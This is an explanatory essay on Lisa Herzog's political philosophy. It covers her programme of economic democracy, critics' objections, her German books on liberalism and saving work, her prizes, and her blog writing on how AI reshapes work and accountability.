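In *Citizen Knowledge*, Herzog argued that social justice makes it easier for citizens to trust one another as sources of knowledge. In *Blowing holes in economic ideologies* (2021), a University of Groningen interview, she said that democracy is at risk if many people experience the economy as unfair and unequal. In *The Democratic Marketplace*, Herzog (2025) develops these ideas into a programme for general readers. She calls it "economic democracy", by which she means applying democratic principles to the economy, above all the principle that all members of society have equal moral worth.

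Elections are only part of what Herzog means by democracy. In *Resenha da obra "The Democratic Marketplace"*, a review from Chile, Morales Bravo (2026) traces her view to the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought of democracy as a way of life among equals. Her argument about inequality depends on this wider idea. For example, a warehouse worker and the owner of the warehouse each have one vote, but the owner can also give money to politicians, hire better lawyers and pay for better schools, so economic inequality leads to unequal political influence and opportunity. The two live in different neighbourhoods and rarely meet except as boss and subordinate, which Herzog thinks teaches the owner to command and the worker to submit. The race for income and status also teaches both of them to see other people as competitors.

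The first of these effects is the easiest to accept, but also the easiest to address without making incomes more equal, for example by capping political donations, funding legal aid and improving public schools. Herzog replies that many such rules would be unnecessary in a more equal society. The other two effects are harder to reduce through regulation, so her case for equality itself depends more on them, although they are also harder to measure.

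Herzog would tax inheritances and give young people who do not inherit a capital grant to spend on an education, a business or a down payment on a home. She would take more of education and health care out of the market, and prefers rules that stop wealth from concentrating ("predistribution") to taxing it afterwards. A public fund could buy shares in companies and spend the income on public services. A job guarantee would protect people against unemployment. She hesitates to say how equal a society should be, but suggests a ratio of lowest to highest incomes nearer 1:10 than 1:300.

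Many people fear that this would stifle innovation. Herzog answers that childhood poverty has deprived humanity of an unknown number of Einsteins and Curies, that start-up founders come mostly from rich families that can support them if they fail, and that outstanding work requires attention to the task, not to the money. These are good points about inventors, but they apply less to investors, who accept losses on many companies in the hope that one will make them very rich.

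She also warns against trusting old economic models, citing David Card's finding in the 1990s that minimum wages did not destroy jobs as economists had predicted. But Card's best-known study examined a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour. That is a good reason to test economic predictions, but it isn't evidence about what a ratio of 1:10 would do.

### Companies, competition, growth and time

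Herzog's proposals for companies rest on several arguments for workplace democracy, the most fundamental of which concerns power. In politics, people who hold power over others have to answer to them, and she sees no reason to exempt companies. Where nobody holds companies to account, she thinks, markets produce hierarchies like those of feudalism. She calls this "refeudalization". Jürgen Habermas used the term in 1962 for the decline of public debate, although Morales Bravo credits Herzog with coining it.

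A defender of ordinary companies can reply that workers, unlike most citizens, are free to leave. Herzog answers that many can only choose between another boss and insecure work for a subcontractor or online platform. Her answer is convincing for a warehouse worker, but much less so for an engineer with several job offers, who already has some power over an employer.

Herzog also argues that people who take orders all day get little practice in deciding things together, and may come to resent a democracy that seems not to extend to their work. They also know things that managers do not, as she had argued in *Reclaiming the System*, so including them should lead to better decisions. She cites a Norwegian study that linked strong unions to higher productivity, and a German one in which companies with more employee representation did better on social and environmental measures. Both countries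 have long traditions of organized cooperation between employers and workers, so the results may not apply to the United States, the main target of her criticism.

These arguments do not all support the same reform. A company can ask workers for their knowledge without giving them a vote. Only the argument from power requires that workers be able to overrule managers. Herzog wants workers to have a say in their daily work and representatives where the company sets its strategy. She is open to different forms, including employee ownership and cooperatives.

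Herzog would keep markets and competition, but she objects to markets that a few corporations dominate and to competition as the model for life outside markets. Well-regulated markets can spread power among many people, and she thinks it would probably be a mistake to make democratic committees approve every new product. She wants citizens to decide what the economy is for and to judge it by several measures of human and environmental well-being, not just gross domestic product.

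All this takes time that many people do not have. According to a figure Herzog cites, two parents in a middle-class American family who both work full time spend a combined 135 hours a week on paid and unpaid work, or more than nine and a half hours each per day. She therefore proposes a shorter working week and paid sabbaticals, so that people can take part in unions, associations and local projects. This would remove an obstacle for those who want to take part and cannot, though many people would spend the free time with their children or sleeping.

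### Critics from the left and the right

Reviewers on the left liked the book but wanted it to go further. Jacobin's *Capitalism Subverts Democracy* called it "accessible and lucid" but regretted that Herzog hardly engages with more radical traditions. Morales Bravo likewise finds that she hardly engages with socialism. This criticism has some force, given Herzog's earlier remark that Marx may diagnose today's economy better than Smith or Hegel. Morales Bravo also finds that the book raises the environment now and then without making it part of the main argument. Herzog has since taken up the subject in articles on sustainable work and on the economic historian R. H. Tawney.

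The most hostile review, *Is Capitalism Bad for Democracy?* (2026), comes from Lingnan University in Hong Kong and appeared in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. The reviewer defends democratic capitalism, arguing that Herzog exaggerates its harms and greatly understates its benefits, that her own proposals face serious problems, and that extending democratic politics is less promising than many people think. The publication list in the University of Groningen's *Herzog, prof. dr. Lisa*, updated in November 2026, contains no reply to this review or to Jacobin's.

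The charge about benefits concerns a weak point in her programme. Capital grants, generous social insurance and a job guarantee cost money, and a public fund that depends on income from company shares needs profitable companies. If people also work fewer hours, the economy may produce less. Herzog can reply that the rich would pay more and that rested workers produce more per hour, but she still has to show that a society that stops aiming for growth can afford what she promises.

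Her critics' doubt about extending democratic politics is harder to judge, because so much depends on what citizens would decide. In response to Robeyns (2025), *Online discussion on Lisa Herzog's The Democratic Marketplace*, a reader proposed that voters set the central bank's interest rate by online poll. Another answered that the rate would soon fall to zero, since there are more debtors than creditors. Nothing in Herzog's work commits her to such a poll, and *Citizen Knowledge* explains why some questions need experts. But she also wants citizens to set the goals of a whole economy, and she has described at length how badly informed and divided they often are. The warehouse worker knows a lot about the warehouse but probably much less about monetary policy. Her case is therefore stronger for giving workers a say in their companies than for steering the economy by public debate, at least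 until schools and media are much better.

Morales Bravo's strongest objection is that Herzog does not explain how society could move from its present state to the one she proposes. The corporations she blames for the problem have good reason to block her reforms. She cannot reply that she is only describing an ideal society, as John Rawls could, because she sets out to intervene in actual politics. Her own diagnosis adds to the difficulty, because if people are too tired and powerless to take part in democracy, they are also in no position to win the reforms that would give them time and power.

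Herzog can draw a partial answer from history. Workers with longer hours and fewer rights than today's won the eight-hour day, and West Germany gave employees seats on the supervisory boards of coal and steel companies in 1951, when it was still far from an equal society. Such reforms can come one at a time, and each can make the next easier. But unions and mass parties fought for them, and both have since lost members in much of the West. Herzog values unions and recommends experiments, but she does not say who would fight for such reforms now.

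## Public commentary in Germany and writing on AI at work

Before she moved to Groningen, Herzog wrote two books for general readers in Germany, and she has published articles in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung* and *Die Zeit*. In 2025 and 2026 she wrote about artificial intelligence on Crooked Timber, a group blog by academics. In much of this writing, she worries that people talk about markets and technologies as if nobody could shape them, and so overlook those who are already shaping them.

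### A liberalism for everyone

Herzog published *Freiheit gehört nicht nur den Reichen* ("Freedom does not belong only to the rich") in 2014, soon after *Inventing the Market*. By then, "liberal" economic policy in Germany mostly meant deregulating markets, cutting taxes and shrinking the state. In the introduction, she proposes to reconnect "liberal" with the idea of a free life, and to insist that everyone has a claim to one.

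Herzog wants to replace a picture of the economy that has three levels. On the first, the state protects basic rights. On the second, people do as they please within those limits in the market, which is seen as the realm of freedom. On the third, the state takes from the rich and gives to the poor, because the market produces inequality. Political parties argue about how much the state should take, but they mostly share this picture. Anyone who accepts it will think that interfering with the market reduces freedom, and that only some other value, such as equality or solidarity, could make up for the loss.

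For Herzog, freedom means being able to lead a self-determined life, which takes resources as well as protection from coercion. A mother who cannot afford a nursery place may turn down a job even though nobody forbids her to work. A tax that pays for nurseries gives her a choice, but leaves richer people with less money to spend as they like. Both sides can appeal to freedom, so appealing to freedom does not settle the argument by itself. Herzog calls her position "complex liberalism". She does not simply prefer the state to the market, since both can be good or terrible, and she says that Soviet-style planning is no alternative. She also denies that more freedom has to mean ever more material goods.

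Herzog's argument is a good answer to people who treat "free market" as another name for freedom, but she says much less about where the claim to resources ends. She leaves it to political debate whether the mother who is entitled to a nursery place is also entitled to a second degree at forty, how to settle other such conflicts, and who pays, so two readers could accept her whole introduction and still disagree about almost any tax.

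She returned to the subject ten years later in *Eine Verteidigung des Liberalismus* (Herzog 2024), a review of a book by the philosopher Elif Özmen. She remarks on how many different things people call liberal, but finds it plausible to treat liberalism as one coherent tradition of philosophy.

### Why work is worth saving

*Die Rettung der Arbeit* ("Saving Work", 2019) argues against both the hope that machines will abolish work and the belief that nobody can steer the digital transformation of the economy.

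Herzog argues against the first group that people get more from work than an income. She cites a study of supermarket cashiers by the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras. Their job offered little prestige or self-fulfilment, but they did not want to give it up even if they had other ways to support themselves. It made them feel useful, gave them some independence and brought them into contact with other people. They disliked particular working conditions and having no say. In *Die Sozialität der Arbeit*, an interview about the book, Herzog (2019) said this social side of work was neglected because economists concentrate on pay and the wider public on self-fulfilment. The cashiers are a good example because their work is less obviously appealing than a surgeon's or a professor's. But people can also find company and a sense of purpose in a choir or a volunteer fire brigade, so the study supports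 improving paid work but does not show that nothing could replace it.

Herzog is sceptical of an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It would support people who lose their jobs and might let workers leave a bad employer, but it would not retrain people or give them a say in how companies organize work. According to a review by the sociologist Hipp (2020), in *Erwerbsarbeit und Digitalisierung*, the lack of a say is her main objection.

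Herzog may underrate the power to leave a job. In the same interview, she explained that the labour market differs from other markets because most workers cannot afford to stay out of it, specialized workers have few employers to choose from, and changing jobs can mean uprooting a whole life. Employers know this, and it gives them power. A sufficiently generous basic income would remove the first disadvantage, and a boss who knows that the staff can afford to quit has a reason to listen to them. Herzog is open to a basic income as part of a much larger package.

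She also returned to the question of desert from *Inventing the Market*, this time using economists' own model. If a bakery hires three equally good workers, the first might add €50 an hour to its income, the second €40 and the third €30, because each new worker has less left to do. In the standard model, all three earn the €30 that the last one adds, although they bring in €40 on average. Herzog says that even in this model, a wage does not equal a person's economic contribution. An economist could answer that the bakery would lose only €30 an hour if any one of them left, and that this is the contribution that matters. But that way of counting needs an argument, which people who say that the market simply pays us what we are worth usually don't give. Outside the model, she adds, pay depends on family background, discrimination and luck. People who start their careers in a boom can earn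 more for the rest of their lives.

### Who answers for a computer's decision?

*Die Rettung der Arbeit* continues the argument about responsibility that Herzog made in *Reclaiming the System*. When many people share the work, digital technology can make it even harder to say who is to blame. Hipp summarizes the problem as employees getting easier to monitor while decision-makers get harder to hold liable.

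Hipp's example is software that selects job applicants. If a company trains it on past hiring decisions, it may reject women who took time off to raise children. The programmer can then say that the data came from the company, the company that it bought the software to make hiring more objective, and the personnel officer that she only followed its recommendation, which leaves the rejected women with nobody to complain to. But digital systems also keep records, and these can reveal a pattern of discrimination that would have stayed hidden if a prejudiced manager had made the decisions. Herzog sees this as an opportunity, though it depends on someone outside the personnel department having the right to examine the records.

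Performance measures raise a similar problem. A call centre can record how long a call lasts more easily than whether it solved the caller's problem. If it rewards short calls, its staff will learn to get rid of difficult callers. Herzog wants employees to help decide how companies measure their performance, and to be able to refuse, as a group, measures that are likely to do harm. She warns that bad indicators can lead people to exploit themselves.

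According to Hipp, these worries lead Herzog to call for stronger social protection as jobs become less secure, and for schools and universities to admit people of all ages. She wants some of the gains from digital technology to pay for this. She also wants tighter rules for internet companies and for employers who pass their business risks on to workers, for example by calling them in only when there is work. She answers the objection that internet companies are too big for any national government to control by noting that the European Union has some 500 million inhabitants, most of them customers with money to spend.

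Laws can only set the framework, so Herzog also wants more democracy inside companies. She draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist because negotiating a separate contract for every task takes time and money, and it is often cheaper to have a boss who gives orders. Herzog argues that digital communication weakens this defence of hierarchy because it makes consulting a large workforce much cheaper. She admits that it also makes monitoring workers cheaper, and companies will use it in whichever way suits the people in charge. She would therefore have employees or their representatives elect the board, which she expects would also affect executives' pay.

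### A beautiful vision

Walther Müller-Jentsch, a retired sociologist of industrial relations, criticizes Herzog's book in *Vergangenheit und Zukunft abhängiger Arbeit im Kontext kapitalistischer Dynamik und Entfaltung* (2019). He calls it rather lightweight and suggests that it won prizes because it hurts nobody. He complains that Coase's theory contains contracts and hierarchies but no basic conflict of interest between employers and employees, and that such conflicts enter Herzog's book only in the second-to-last chapter. He also objects that she calls on people to defend workers' rights and win back democratic control but leaves it vague who should do this and against whom. He points out that she credits Frederick Taylor with the assembly line, which was Henry Ford's. He still grants that her vision is beautiful and that she deserves credit for bringing working conditions into political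 theory.

The remark about prizes is unfair, and letting employees elect the board, as the book proposes, would hurt some people a good deal. But he is right that the book leaves out its opponents. When the interviewer in *Die Sozialität der Arbeit* suggested that top managers would never go along with her plans, Herzog agreed that they would resist and asked whether overcoming their resistance wouldn't be worth it in the long run. Her answer gives a reason to try but doesn't explain how to overcome the resistance. Reviewers raised much the same objection to *The Democratic Marketplace* seven years later.

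The book was explicitly not for specialists, and Hipp recommended it as a model of how to bring research to the public. She was writing during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people were suddenly working from home and others had lost their jobs. She thought they were getting a foretaste of what Herzog had described.

The pandemic also led to an international campaign for ideas Herzog shared. In May 2020 Ferreras, the sociologist Dominique Méda and the management scholar Julie Battilana published an appeal in newspapers around the world. They argued that the crisis had shown how much everyone depends on workers who have no say in their companies. They wanted to give employees a share in company decisions, guarantee everyone a job and make the economy environmentally sustainable. Thousands of researchers signed the appeal. Herzog took part in Democratizing Work, the network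 that grew out of it, and contributed to the book that followed.

### Four prizes

In 2019, *Die Rettung der Arbeit* won the €25,000 Tractatus essay prize of the Philosophicum Lech, an annual philosophy conference in Austria. The same year, Herzog received the €100,000 German Prize for Philosophy and Social Ethics from the Max Uwe Redler Foundation. TUM's *Deutscher Preis für Philosophie und Sozialethik 2019 für Prof. Dr. Lisa Herzog* lists *Freiheit gehört nicht nur den Reichen* and *Die Rettung der Arbeit* as the works the prize honoured. In a statement published by the Stifterverband, the jury praised her for combining an academic career with the role of a public intellectual, and for contributing constructively to subjects that ideological debates often obscure.

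The city of Cologne awarded Herzog its Hans Böckler Prize, named after a German trade union leader, in 2021. That December, the Schader Foundation in Darmstadt announced that she would receive its 2022 prize. The annual €15,000 prize goes to a social scientist whose research and public activities help to solve social problems. The foundation chose Herzog for her work on markets, justice and economic ethics, according to the University of Groningen's *Schader Prize awarded to Lisa Herzog for groundbreaking work* (2021). She accepted the prize in Darmstadt on 22 June 2022. In a speech at the ceremony, *Laudatio auf Lisa Herzog*, Muench said that Herzog's earlier thoughts on how democracies handle knowledge, which used Brexit and Donald Trump's presidency as examples, read like a preview of the arguments about science during the pandemic.

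### What a task means to the person doing it

Herzog's writing on AI grew out of these interests. In "Old Facts, New Beginnings" (2021), an article on algorithmic decision-making, she turned again to Hannah Arendt, who thought that people can always begin something new. A program that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend uses old facts about that prisoner and others. If he has decided to live differently, this can affect the prediction only once the change shows up in the data, and by then he may have been denied parole because of the prediction.

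Her posts on Crooked Timber are more personal. *AI, proofing, and the meaning of what we do* (Herzog, 2025) begins with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who, by moving his arm, is pumping water, poisoning the people in a house and overthrowing a regime. One action can fall under many descriptions, and Herzog thinks this matters a great deal for AI at work. When she checked the proofs of an article, she was correcting misprints, but she also saw it as an act of care that completed a long piece of work. A manager who sees only the correction of misprints will think that nothing is lost when software takes over.

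Herzog applied the same thought to teaching in *The text is not the product* (2026), where she argues that a student's essay is a by-product and that the real purpose of the course is what happens to the student who writes it. Another dean had told a meeting that students could have AI summarize 500 pages. Herzog asked why anyone would hire a graduate who had read only the summary, and how such a person could add to what is in the 500 pages.

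The philosopher Kenny Easwaran replied in the comments that this counts only against using AI to write the essay. A student could also discuss the 500 pages with an AI, or try to explain them to one that argues back, and might learn faster that way. Herzog answered that she was not against every use of AI in teaching, but wondered whether it would be nicer for students to do this together. She feared that AI would give them an easy way to avoid making friends. Easwaran seems right about learning. Herzog's reply changes the subject to company, though she had also valued company in the cashiers' work.

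She also holds that AI cannot care about anything because it is a machine and cannot be hurt, whereas a human author stands by a text and may suffer for it. She offers little argument for this, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever have interests. Her point about accountability does not depend on the answer. If a bank's chatbot gives a customer wrong advice, someone at the bank ought to answer for it, whether or not the chatbot can feel anything.

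### The leaflet in Normandy

In August 2026 Herzog and her husband visited a castle garden in Normandy, where the woman at the ticket counter asked them to check a new German leaflet. An AI had translated it, and they spent much of their visit correcting mistakes, such as a lookout point labelled a "point of view" on the map. Her husband remarked that they were probably robbing a local translator of a job.

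In *AI and the reshuffling of labor*, Herzog (2026) writes that she had thought a lot about algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, instruct, monitor or assess workers, but had overlooked customers. A company can split a job into tasks, give some to a machine and leave the rest to the customer. The service gets cheaper because work has shifted to the customer, not because anyone has saved work. Herzog found this fun in Normandy, but a few days later, in a post office, she heard an old man describe trying to get a mistake corrected by phone. Automated systems had added new spelling mistakes, and his phone battery had run out while he waited.

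The economist John Quiggin, who also writes for Crooked Timber, questioned the story about the leaflet. He wrote that the garden might never have paid a translator, in which case there would have been no German version without AI. This is even more likely for languages with only a few million speakers. He imagined a cheap machine translation of the Library of Congress's whole digital collection into some 200 languages, which would create a huge amount of potential work for human translators polishing the results. Herzog conceded that AI might be of real benefit in translation. She could imagine the machine translation, but doubted that the work for humans would follow. Quiggin replied that people don't need to wait for such a project, since they can already translate whatever they like on their own computers. He also noted that machine translation had been improving gradually for decades,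 and thought that both the predictions of mass unemployment and the purists' complaints were exaggerated.

Quiggin is right that readers gain from machine translation whenever the alternative was no translation. Herzog worries about translators, and a commenter who had left the trade explained how both could be right. Clients now offer proofreading rates, but finding the mistakes still takes a translator's skill. If fewer people can make a living from translation, good translators may be scarce when a contract or a court case needs one.

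In the post, Herzog also says she is still waiting for cases in which AI brings humanity real progress, but her own concession about translation counts against this. She draws mainly on leaflets, phone queues and office work, and does not consider research or medicine, where the case for AI's benefits might be stronger. One garden's leaflet is also weak evidence of what the best systems can do, and a better program can make evidence such as the "point of view" error out of date within months.

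Her argument about power is more durable because it does not assume that AI works badly. Another commenter had almost the opposite experience to the old man's. A website had repeatedly failed to renew his vehicle registration. The licensing office's new AI assistant flagged his case as unusual and passed it on, and an employee called him within twenty minutes and solved the problem. The old man was stuck partly because the software was bad, but also because nobody had given him a way around it. A company that wants to save on staff can fail to provide one even when its software is excellent.

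A union representative gave Herzog an example from nursing. Nurses used to write up their conversations with patients, and now AI can produce a transcript. If the software works perfectly, it saves time. But writing the notes was also a quiet moment in a hard shift, and an employer who fills it with another patient makes the job more exhausting. If the nurses could decide, they could use the time for longer conversations instead. Herzog expects employers to make most such decisions alone. She predicts more "bad" jobs, in which software instructs and controls people, and a wider gap between these and the good ones. Her examples show how this could happen, but she gives no figures on pay, hours or working conditions, which a forecast for the whole economy would need.

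In 2019 Herzog thought the outcome was open. She believed machines might take over exhausting routine work and leave people more time for each other, and that the technology might even help emancipate employees. In her 2026 post she still hopes to be wrong about AI, but sees little reason for hope in the present balance of power. She ends by suggesting that universities teach students strategies of resistance as well as critical thinking.
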